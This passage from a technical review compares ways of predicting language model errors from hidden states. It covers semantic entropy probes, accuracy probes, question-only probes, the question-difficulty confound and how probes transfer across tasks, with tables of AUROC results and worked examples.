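| Model | Answer length | SEP's lead over the accuracy probe (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | full sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |
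| Llama-2-70B | full sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about which datasets the probes were trained on. The caption of a figure showing layer-by-layer results says they were trained on every dataset except the test one, while the main text says they were trained on one dataset and tested on the rest. According to the appendix, each probe behind the results in the table was trained on a single dataset, and the score for a test dataset is the average over the probes trained on the other three.

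An accuracy probe trained on a single dataset can learn patterns specific to that dataset, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that broader training improved P(IK) on a task not included in its training. The SEPs' leads in the table may therefore be larger than they would be against an accuracy probe with more varied training. However, if the caption describes the layer-by-layer results correctly, SEPs also stayed ahead for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B when both kinds of probe were trained on three datasets.

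The advantage for Llama-2-7B was especially large on BioASQ, the dataset with the yes-no questions. Repeating the comparison without those questions would show how much of the advantage depends on them.

Three methods that sample answers detected errors better than SEPs on unfamiliar tasks: semantic entropy itself, plain entropy over the samples, and a version of P(True) that lists sampled answers in its prompt. Each required ten extra answers per question. Semantic entropy and plain entropy also need no training data, so they can't do worse on a new task because it differs from the data they were trained on, as a probe can.

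### Two explanations for the better transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is a better target for a probe than correctness. How much a model's answers vary is a property of the model, so its hidden states should contain information about it, whereas whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the model and on how well someone marked it. They marked short answers by word overlap with a reference answer, a method that can reject a correct answer if its wording is unexpected. On familiar data, their probes had clearly higher AUROC for predicting entropy than for predicting correctness, which supports this explanation.

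That evidence shows that entropy is easier to predict, but not that probes trained on it transfer better. The yes-no questions in BioASQ made entropy very easy to predict, for a reason that would not help on a dataset without such questions.

They also suggest that accuracy probes learn which subjects in the training data the model gets right, which doesn't help on a dataset about other subjects. SEPs may instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the facts it needs.

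This is plausible, but entropy labels allow a similar shortcut. If the model is bad at history, its answers to history questions probably vary more too, so a SEP could also learn to recognise the subject. The researchers tested neither explanation directly and left the link to retrieval for future work.

### Later comparisons

The closest thing to a replication found the opposite. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of probe as baselines for their own detector, which uses the model's uncertainty at each token. They tested Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, BioASQ and a collection of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They reported macro-F1, which computes a score reflecting both missed errors and false alarms for each class, right answers and wrong answers, and averages the two.

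The accuracy probe scored higher than the SEP on all three datasets, both on familiar data (0.68 to 0.70 against 0.61 to 0.66) and on unfamiliar data (0.54 to 0.66 against 0.52 to 0.62). The SEP's score fell slightly less on average from familiar to unfamiliar data.

Two features of this experiment put the SEP at a disadvantage. Macro-F1 depends on a cut-off, and the SEP's cut-off separates high entropy from low entropy, so it may not be the best one for separating wrong answers from right ones. Vathul and colleagues also sampled only three answers per training question, so semantic entropy could take only three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10) and the training labels were crude. On the other hand, they read the last layer for both probes, and Kossen and colleagues had found that late layers worked best for SEPs on most of their smaller models. A result from one small model is not enough to overturn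 the original finding, but it shows that the SEP's advantage doesn't always hold.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares an accuracy probe with semantic entropy itself, the signal that SEPs are trained to predict, in four small models on TriviaQA. The probe used only the question, while semantic entropy was computed from several sampled answers.

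| Model | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Accuracy probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

The better method evidently depends on the model. The two scores had only moderate rank correlations, from 0.34 to 0.54, so each catches some errors that the other misses.

Semantic entropy looked much weaker in a broader benchmark. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets and computed semantic entropy from five samples. Its AUROC, averaged over the question-answering datasets, was between 0.59 and 0.66 for the four main models. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it and needs only one pass, scored 0.67 to 0.76. The average includes multiple-choice questions and other formats with few possible meanings,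 where semantic entropy has less to measure. Even so, a SEP that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would have been a worse detector than perplexity.

The benchmark also includes a SEP, which Li and colleagues describe as approximating semantic entropy from a single answer. Its AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. An accuracy probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's method scored higher for all four models, though the difference was almost zero for Llama 3.1 8B and 16 points for Qwen3 8B. Li and colleagues tested both probes on held-out questions from the training datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would transfer to other datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SEP also scored far higher than semantic entropy itself (0.810 against 0.625), which is surprising because the probe is meant to approximate it.

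### Errors that a model repeats every time

The main objection to SEPs is that their training labels measure whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 and the question is labeled "low", just as it would be if the model had answered "Canberra" every time. Training therefore pushes the probe to give consistent wrong answers the same score as consistent right ones, and a probe that predicted entropy more accurately would only do this more reliably.

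OATML warns that semantic entropy won't catch errors when a model has learned false facts or a faulty way of reasoning, or when its training doesn't apply to a new setting. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is an example of the last case. In the online shop described earlier, choosing a colour resets the shirt's size, but the agent doesn't know this. If asked ten times what the order will contain, the agent would probably predict a medium shirt every time, so the entropy would be 0 even though the prediction was false.

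Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly detectors do on such errors. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's greedy answer, and as inconsistent if any did not. They then tested how well different methods separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which consists of science questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs.

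| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

In most cases semantic entropy did worse than chance on the self-consistent errors. These errors varied even less than the correct answers, so they looked safer. This is largely because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their lack of variation, which guarantees low entropy. The accuracy probes' results are more informative, because the selection didn't use hidden states. These probes also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance, even when trained on the other dataset. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that entropy labels leave out.

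Tan and colleagues did not test SEPs. The objection still needs to be tested on them, because an imperfect imitation of semantic entropy could, by luck, detect some errors that semantic entropy misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy itself on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that models tend to learn from human writing and repeat confidently. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the difference was so small that the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness.

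TruthfulQA is a worst case by design. Elsewhere, the objection matters more if models often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Tan and colleagues counted these self-consistent errors, as well as inconsistent ones, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of the errors as models grow.

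Phillips and colleagues found the same problem. For Qwen3 4B, many TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0, and the model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly. The accuracy probe's risk scores for these questions varied widely and were often higher for the errors. On BioASQ, the researchers tried to reduce Ministral 8B's error rate to 15% or less by having it decline the riskiest questions. With entropy-based scores alone, the model could not reach this target without declining nearly every question, because confident errors remained among the questions that looked safest.

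To address this, Phillips and colleagues used a small logistic regression to combine an entropy-based score with the accuracy probe's output into one estimate of risk. This generally detected errors better than the entropy score alone, including when that score came from a SEP. With a SEP, the combined method still needs only one pass, but training it requires known correct answers, which SEPs were designed to do without. The reported gains may be slightly too high because the combination was fitted on the same examples as the accuracy probe.

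Tan and colleagues instead used a second language model, because different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They fed each answer to the second model, trained an accuracy probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of its score and the score from the original model's probe. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, using Llama3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869, and the best weighting gave no weight to the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states.

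## Probes on the question alone, and what they add to question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues finetuned their whole model to produce P(IK). Later researchers froze the model and fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. These probes predict success fairly well on trivia, mathematics and code. But some questions are harder than others, and a classifier given only the question's text can often detect that too.

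### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They asked six open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, questions from TriviaQA, saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, and checked the answers. For each model they averaged the hidden states of the questions it got right and, separately, of those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction:

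score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), μ is (2, 1), and a question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages. The main results concern only ranking, because the score is not a probability.

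The models always gave their most likely answer, and every question was open-ended to make lucky guesses rare. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer for each model. The best layer ranged from near the middle (14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B) to near the end (76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). They fitted the direction on other trivia questions and tested it, unchanged, on five more datasets. Three contain factual questions about the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The other two are arithmetic, such as 531 times 955, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

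For comparison, the team asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly as a percentage. They also trained two text-only classifiers on the same labels of right and wrong answers. The only input to these classifiers was an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. One was a logistic regression and the other used boosted decision trees, which can fit more complicated patterns. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

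| Test questions | Probe | Text-only, logistic regression | Text-only, decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the decision trees beat the probe for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11 AUROC. A probe's AUROC of 0.78 on familiar questions is therefore not evidence that it uses any information beyond the wording. A more flexible probe might have done better, but the researchers wanted to know whether a single direction was enough.

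On the other factual datasets the order reversed, with the probe beating the trees for all six models. The probe lost to the logistic regression only once, for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals. The trees had apparently learned patterns specific to trivia, while the probe's direction still worked for questions about cities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. The results show that the probe transfers better, but embeddings and hidden states differ in many ways, and a language model's hidden states may simply represent the fame of a city or person better. Hidden states from a different language model would be a fairer comparison, and the small self-prediction advantage in Kadavath and colleagues' two-model test suggests that a probe on those states might do nearly as well.

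Some individual scores also suggest that high scores go with familiar subjects, even when the model gets the fact wrong, as with the well-known names discussed earlier. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while the correct answer for the actor Jim Carter scored very low. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high, although the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. When a model answered "I don't know", the question was usually at the low end of the direction.

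One of several possible causes of the failure on GSM8K is that the example answers in the prompt gave only a final number. The models therefore had to solve multi-step problems without writing out any steps, and they got only 11% to 44% right. Training on more trivia questions didn't help, as the AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training-set size. On other datasets, about 160 training questions were enough for fairly good results, and 2,560 matched the full set of about 48,500.

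With a cut-off chosen on the training data, a direction fitted to GSM8K itself classified GSM8K answers with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.50 for the trivia direction. These figures evidently give right and wrong answers equal weight, since otherwise calling every answer wrong would score at least 0.56. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on these problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

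### Success in mathematics and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems and let the models write out their reasoning. They tried every layer and several token positions at the end of the prompt, including the formatting tokens that chat models add after a user's message, and kept the combination that worked best on validation data. For most of the mathematics results, they sampled five answers per problem, took the most common one, and labelled it right or wrong.

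The main text-only baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a problem by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A linear classifier predicted success from those weights. A simpler baseline used only the number of words. Averaged over three mathematics datasets, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for TF-IDF and 0.66 for length.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings. Moving from low to high raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 86.6% to 92.0%, but lowered the probe's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the hidden state at the start. This is plausible, because more of the outcome then depends on text the model hasn't written yet, but their results for individual datasets support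 this inference less clearly.

| Dataset | Test problems | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 / 0.771 | 0.842 / 0.781 | 0.855 / 0.783 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 / 0.692 | 0.735 / 0.649 | 0.691 / 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 / 0.670 | 0.660 / 0.580 | 0.680 / 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 / 0.602 | 0.600 / 0.528 | 0.375 / 0.339 |

The average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME, and about four-fifths of its fall comes from AIME, a contest with 30 problems. At the high setting the model got only two of them wrong, so the AUROC of 0.375 is calculated from 56 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On MATH, the largest dataset, the probe did not get worse. The declines of about 0.1 on AMC and GSM8K are better evidence that longer reasoning matters. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the average at the high setting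 back to 0.76, but that average is also affected by the small number of wrong answers on AIME.

The probe beat TF-IDF by 0.05 to 0.10, except on AIME. On programming problems, its lead was sometimes smaller. When predicting whether at least one of five programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would pass the tests, the probe reached 0.91 and TF-IDF 0.86. For a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek, TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe.

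The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings calculated from secondary school students' results, so what people find hard can be compared directly with what models find hard. Probes trained to predict these ratings had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with them (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Probes trained to predict the model's own success rate had correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Noise may explain part of this gap, since the success rates for GPT-OSS came from only five attempts per problem. But the two Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem, and their probes still reached only 0.64.

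A model's hidden states thus predict how hard people find a problem better than they predict how well the model will do. The probes for model success still captured more than human difficulty, because they predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the students' ratings did at every reasoning setting. Human difficulty and model difficulty also diverged more as the model reasoned for longer.

### Choosing a model for each problem

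If a probe can estimate each model's chance of success before any of them answers, a system can send easy problems to a cheap model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options and chose the one with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated chance of success for option i, cᵢ is its average cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take a cheap model with a cost of 0.1, an expensive one with a cost of 1, and λ = 0.4. If their chances on a problem are 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.86 and 0.55, and the cheap model gets the problem. If the chances are 0.30 and 0.80, the values are 0.26 and 0.40, and the expensive one gets it.

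On MATH, this router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high reasoning for about $13 instead of $40. Most of that saving didn't require a probe, since GPT-OSS at medium reasoning got 91.4% on its own for about $12. On GSM8K, sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as using the router and cost slightly less.

The probes did contribute something, since assigning MATH problems at random cost about $16 and gave only 89% accuracy. Routing without regard to cost reached 93%, one percentage point above the best single option. Routing with perfect predictions of which options would succeed would have reached 96% for about $6, so better estimates could save much more.

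### Probes that could not foresee wrong answers

Ashok and May (2025) had a much less encouraging result in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. They also trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt, mainly at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict what the model would eventually do. The probes worked well for many behaviours, often predicting which option the model would choose after reasoning about a multiple-choice question and whether it would decline to answer. On 27 classification datasets, using the probe's prediction when it was confident enough and letting the model reason otherwise cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

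But when they trained probes on the multiple-choice questions to predict whether the answer would be wrong, accuracy was close to chance (they give no figures). Their explanation is that a linear probe can use only information already in the hidden states, so it can't detect an error when those states contain no sign of it.

That accounts for confident misconceptions but not for all errors. The trivia results suggest that a model's hidden states can show that it lacks a fact. Differences in the experiments probably explain part of the disagreement.

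One difference is the number of possible answers. Ashok and May reduced every question to two options, the right answer and a random wrong one, so a model that guessed would still be right about half the time. Suppose a model can answer 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest. If the questions are open-ended, nearly all 40 guesses are wrong, and a probe that detected guessing perfectly would have an AUROC of almost 1. With two options, about 20 of the guesses are right, and the probe gives them the same scores as the 20 wrong ones, so its AUROC falls to 0.875. Lucky guesses therefore make errors harder to predict, but they can't by themselves reduce a good probe's AUROC to chance.

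The model also wrote an explanation before choosing, and the outcome could depend on that explanation. The questions may matter even more, because TriviaQA's subjects range from very famous to very obscure, while the questions in a medical entrance exam all look similarly difficult. A probe that works mainly by recognising hard questions should do badly on a dataset where hard and easy questions look alike.

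### The difficulty confound

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example of an agent's two programming tasks in which a score reached a pooled AUROC of 0.90 without separating right attempts from wrong ones within either task. Suppose a model answers question A correctly in nine attempts out of ten and question B in one out of ten. A score that only identifies the question gives 0.9 to every attempt at A and 0.1 to every attempt at B, so it ranks most right attempts above most wrong ones.

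Ten answers are right (nine to A, one to B) and ten are wrong (one to A, nine to B), which makes 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | right answer scores higher | 81 |
| A | A | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| B | A | 1 | wrong answer scores higher | 0 |

The contributions add up to 90, and 81 of them come from comparing A with B. Within either question every pair is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. More generally, if the success rates are p and 1 − p, with p above one half, the pooled AUROC is p² + p(1 − p) = p. Success rates of 70% and 30% would give 0.70.

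Pooling can also make a large improvement look small. A better score might still place every attempt at A above every attempt at B, but also rank the right attempts at each question above the wrong ones. The 18 ties would become wins, raising the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99 and the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

A probe that reads only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, so its within-question AUROC is always 0.5. It can still be useful, because knowing that a model fails a question nine times in ten is a good reason not to ask the model that question. But it can only estimate how difficult the question is for that model, so it should be judged on whether it does this better than a predictor that sees only the question's text. Probes that read part of an answer or an action can also distinguish between attempts at the same question, and for them the within-question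 comparison is the more demanding test.

### Comparison with a reader of the question

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, compared their probes with a strong text-only classifier. HARISSA is a system that helps a small local model decide whether to answer directly, reason first, or pass a question to a person. The main experiments used Qwen 3.5 4B on two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The classifier was ModernBERT, a separate language model that the researchers trained to predict from the question alone whether Qwen would be right.

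ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA, averaged over direct answers and answers after reasoning. BBH combines 16 kinds of task, some of which involve tracking three, five or seven objects, so the text of a BBH question is probably a much better guide to its difficulty than the text of a medical exam question.

HARISSA finetunes Qwen so that its hidden states better predict success, and the paper's headline AUROCs for probes come from that finetuned model. The table shows the results for the frozen model, which are more comparable with the other studies in this section. The frozen-model results come from single training runs, so their averages differ slightly from those above.

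| Dataset and way of answering | Text-only classifier | Probe at end of question | Probe at end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 |
| MedQA, after reasoning | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 |
| MedMCQA, after reasoning | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| BBH, direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| BBH, after reasoning | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 |

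The question probe beat the text baseline in every row, but only by 0.02 to 0.07 AUROC. On BBH, the probe reached 0.828, while ModernBERT reached 0.805 without access to Qwen's hidden states. On the medical questions, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.6. Ashok and May also used MedMCQA as one of their datasets, which makes their near-chance results on multiple-choice questions less surprising.

The probe predicts slightly better from the hidden state than ModernBERT does from the text, but this result doesn't show why. Alkiek and colleagues interpret the difference as information about what Qwen in particular knows. However, ModernBERT was trained on Qwen's own successes and failures, so it could also have learned which subjects Qwen is weak in.

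Even after finetuning, the question probe was often too weak to be useful. When the researchers tuned the single-model version of HARISSA, the best setting on all three datasets was to always generate a direct answer first, without using the probe. The probe was more useful on a server with four sizes of Qwen, where the system could use it to skip the smallest model before that model wrote anything. Without this skipping step, accuracy on MedQA was 6.3 points lower at a similar speed.

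### Two answers to the same question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe both across questions and within them. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion weights and is looped, meaning that it runs the same stack of 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were artificial logic puzzles in which the model had to decide, from some facts and rules, whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

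The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so unlike a question-only probe, it could give different scores to different attempts at the same question. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. On an initial set of 599 puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote).

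That comparison left out difficulty, so Kirin generated 1,164 harder puzzles and built a stronger baseline. It combined token confidence with facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the prompt, the number of reasoning steps required, and which option was correct. (A system facing a new puzzle wouldn't know the correct option, but the hidden states contained information about it, so Kirin included it as a control.)

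| Predictor | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence alone | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The baseline now predicted as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to it still raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval was wide (−0.006 to 0.109), partly because the test data contained only 59 wrong answers. When the baseline lacked the facts about the puzzle, the apparent gain on the same data was 0.153.

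Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%. The probe therefore detected something about the individual attempt beyond the puzzle's difficulty.

The probe may simply have detected, from the early tokens, how soon an answer would reach its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the others. A TF-IDF classifier given only the same visible text did as well as the probe, picking the right answer in 75% of the original 73 pairs. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related Ouro model, and neither figure is clearly different from chance.

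### Comparison with the model's output confidence

A language model's token probabilities can also warn of errors, and they require little extra work because the model already computes them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal these probabilities already contain. The study used ordinary Wikipedia text and measured error by the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

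On GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Carmichael then removed what two simpler quantities could explain: the highest probability the model gave to any next token, and the overall size of the hidden state. The method ranks all tokens on each measure, subtracts the part of the probe's ranks and the loss ranks that these two quantities predict, and correlates what is left. The correlation fell to 0.289, nearly all of the drop coming from the highest probability. (Twenty repetitions at a later layer gave an average of 0.282.)

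Stricter controls reduced the correlation further, to 0.211 after accounting for how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens. In a separate test, Carmichael added a control that used a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer, and a correlation of 0.140 remained. Across 14 models from six families, the basic control removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%.

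The amount left depended heavily on the model. It was 0.313 for Mistral 7B but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Yet Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a correctness direction in the same Llama model with an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia. Both results can be true because predicting the next word of an article is different from predicting whether an answer will be right. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, so a high loss often doesn't indicate a mistake.

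The question-only studies lack a control. The forward pass that produces the hidden state at the end of a question also produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer, but neither Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues report how well those probabilities predict success on their datasets. The percentages that models state are a poor substitute, since several models' percentages had AUROCs close to 0.5.

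Some evidence suggests that probes can beat token probabilities once an answer is complete. Alkiek and colleagues used different signals to withhold the least trustworthy tenth of their system's answers. On BBH, withholding by the answer probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of questions, compared with 7.6% when they used the probability the model gave to its whole answer. The probe beat standard confidence signals in five of six comparisons, though it benefited from a model finetuned to support it.

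### What a probe has to beat

A probe should outperform a strong text-only classifier trained on the same labels before it is credited with using information from the model's own state. On the initial set of logic puzzles, Kirin's probe scored 0.758, well above the 0.641 for a TF-IDF classifier, but DeBERTa, a finetuned language model, scored 0.770 from the same text. If TF-IDF had been the only baseline, the probe would have seemed to contain information that the text lacked.

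The probe should also improve on the model's token probabilities. The best way to test this is to add the hidden states to a baseline that already contains those probabilities and the visible signs of difficulty, and measure the improvement. Comparing separate AUROCs is less informative, because two predictors can score the same while catching different errors. On Kirin's harder puzzles, the hidden states and the baseline scored almost equally, but the two combined scored higher than either alone.

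A probe meant to detect a mistake in one particular attempt has to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, and do so better than a reader of the text written so far. A question-only probe can't do this. The probe should also beat a similar probe on another model's hidden states, to show that the information is specific to one model rather than available to anything that understands the question.

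A probe that adds nothing to question difficulty can still be useful for routing, because it takes far less compute than DeBERTa and a router only needs good estimates, whatever their source. Separating difficulty from signs of error in a particular attempt matters more for an agent. In an online shop, a difficulty score might be high for orders with many options because they often go wrong, but it would be equally high whether or not the agent noticed that the shirt size had changed.

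## Whether a probe trained on one task works on another

A probe trained on one task usually works on closely related tasks, but on others it loses much of its ability to rank errors. Earlier results were consistent with this: P(IK) ranked questions less well on most tasks outside its training data, SEPs had their clearest lead on unfamiliar datasets, and a direction learned from trivia was nearly useless for school mathematics. Studies focused on transfer suggest that this happens because the direction separating right answers from wrong ones in the hidden states changes from task to task.

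### Reading the words that state the answer

Models often put a short answer inside a longer response. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies between Sydney and Melbourne", a probe at the last token reads a hidden state computed well after the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, such as "Canberra". Probes at this position detected errors better than probes at the end of the question or the end of the response. However, this method needs another program to find the answer within the response.

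Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the datasets it wasn't trained on. Many of the transferred probes beat chance, but a detector that used only the model's output probabilities could match most of their performance. Such transfer is therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain a general sign of truth. Probes did transfer between tasks that need a similar skill, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

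### A different direction for each task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation. They used general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), questions about reading passages (SQuAD), biology questions (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP). Their main probes read the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for an earlier layer, a neighbouring token and two other models.

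Researchers trained one probe on each of seven datasets and calculated its AUROC on all seven, which gave seven same-dataset results and 42 transfers. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset also worked on the others. The biology and mathematics datasets did not follow this pattern, and AUROC dropped substantially in most transfers.

The team then compared the probes' weight vectors using the cosine of the angle between them:

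c = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine between two probes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and NQ probes but below 0.5 for most pairs. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. It used only the difference between average hidden states over 50 labelled examples, so the pattern doesn't depend on logistic regression.

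"Nearly orthogonal" is too strong a description of cosines up to 0.5, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The hidden states in the main experiment have 3,584 dimensions. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would have a good deal in common.

Probes with similar directions also transferred better. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer performance was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues treat the angle between probes as the cause of the transfer failures, but a correlation can't establish that. The 42 transfers are also not independent, because they involve only seven probes.

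Results were similar for sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They ranked answers as well as ordinary probes. For most pairs of datasets, the two sparse probes shared less than 15% of the hidden-state dimensions they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when several dimensions carry similar information, a sparse probe may use any one of them.

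### How the angle affects AUROC

A simplified model shows how much a given angle should matter. Suppose the hidden states of right answers to a new task form a round cloud centred on μ_R, and those of wrong answers a similar cloud centred on μ_W. Both are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance d apart. The best linear probe for this task points straight from μ_W to μ_R. A probe from another task has a weight vector w of length 1, at cosine c to that best direction. Its AUROC follows in four steps:

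1. The probe's score for a hidden state h is w·h, so right answers score higher than wrong ones by w·(μ_R − μ_W) = cd on average.
2. Because w has length 1, the scores within each cloud have a variance of 1.
3. For one random right answer and one random wrong answer, the difference between their scores has a mean of cd and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2.
4. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(cd/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

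For d = 2, the formula gives these values:

| Cosine between the probe and the best direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
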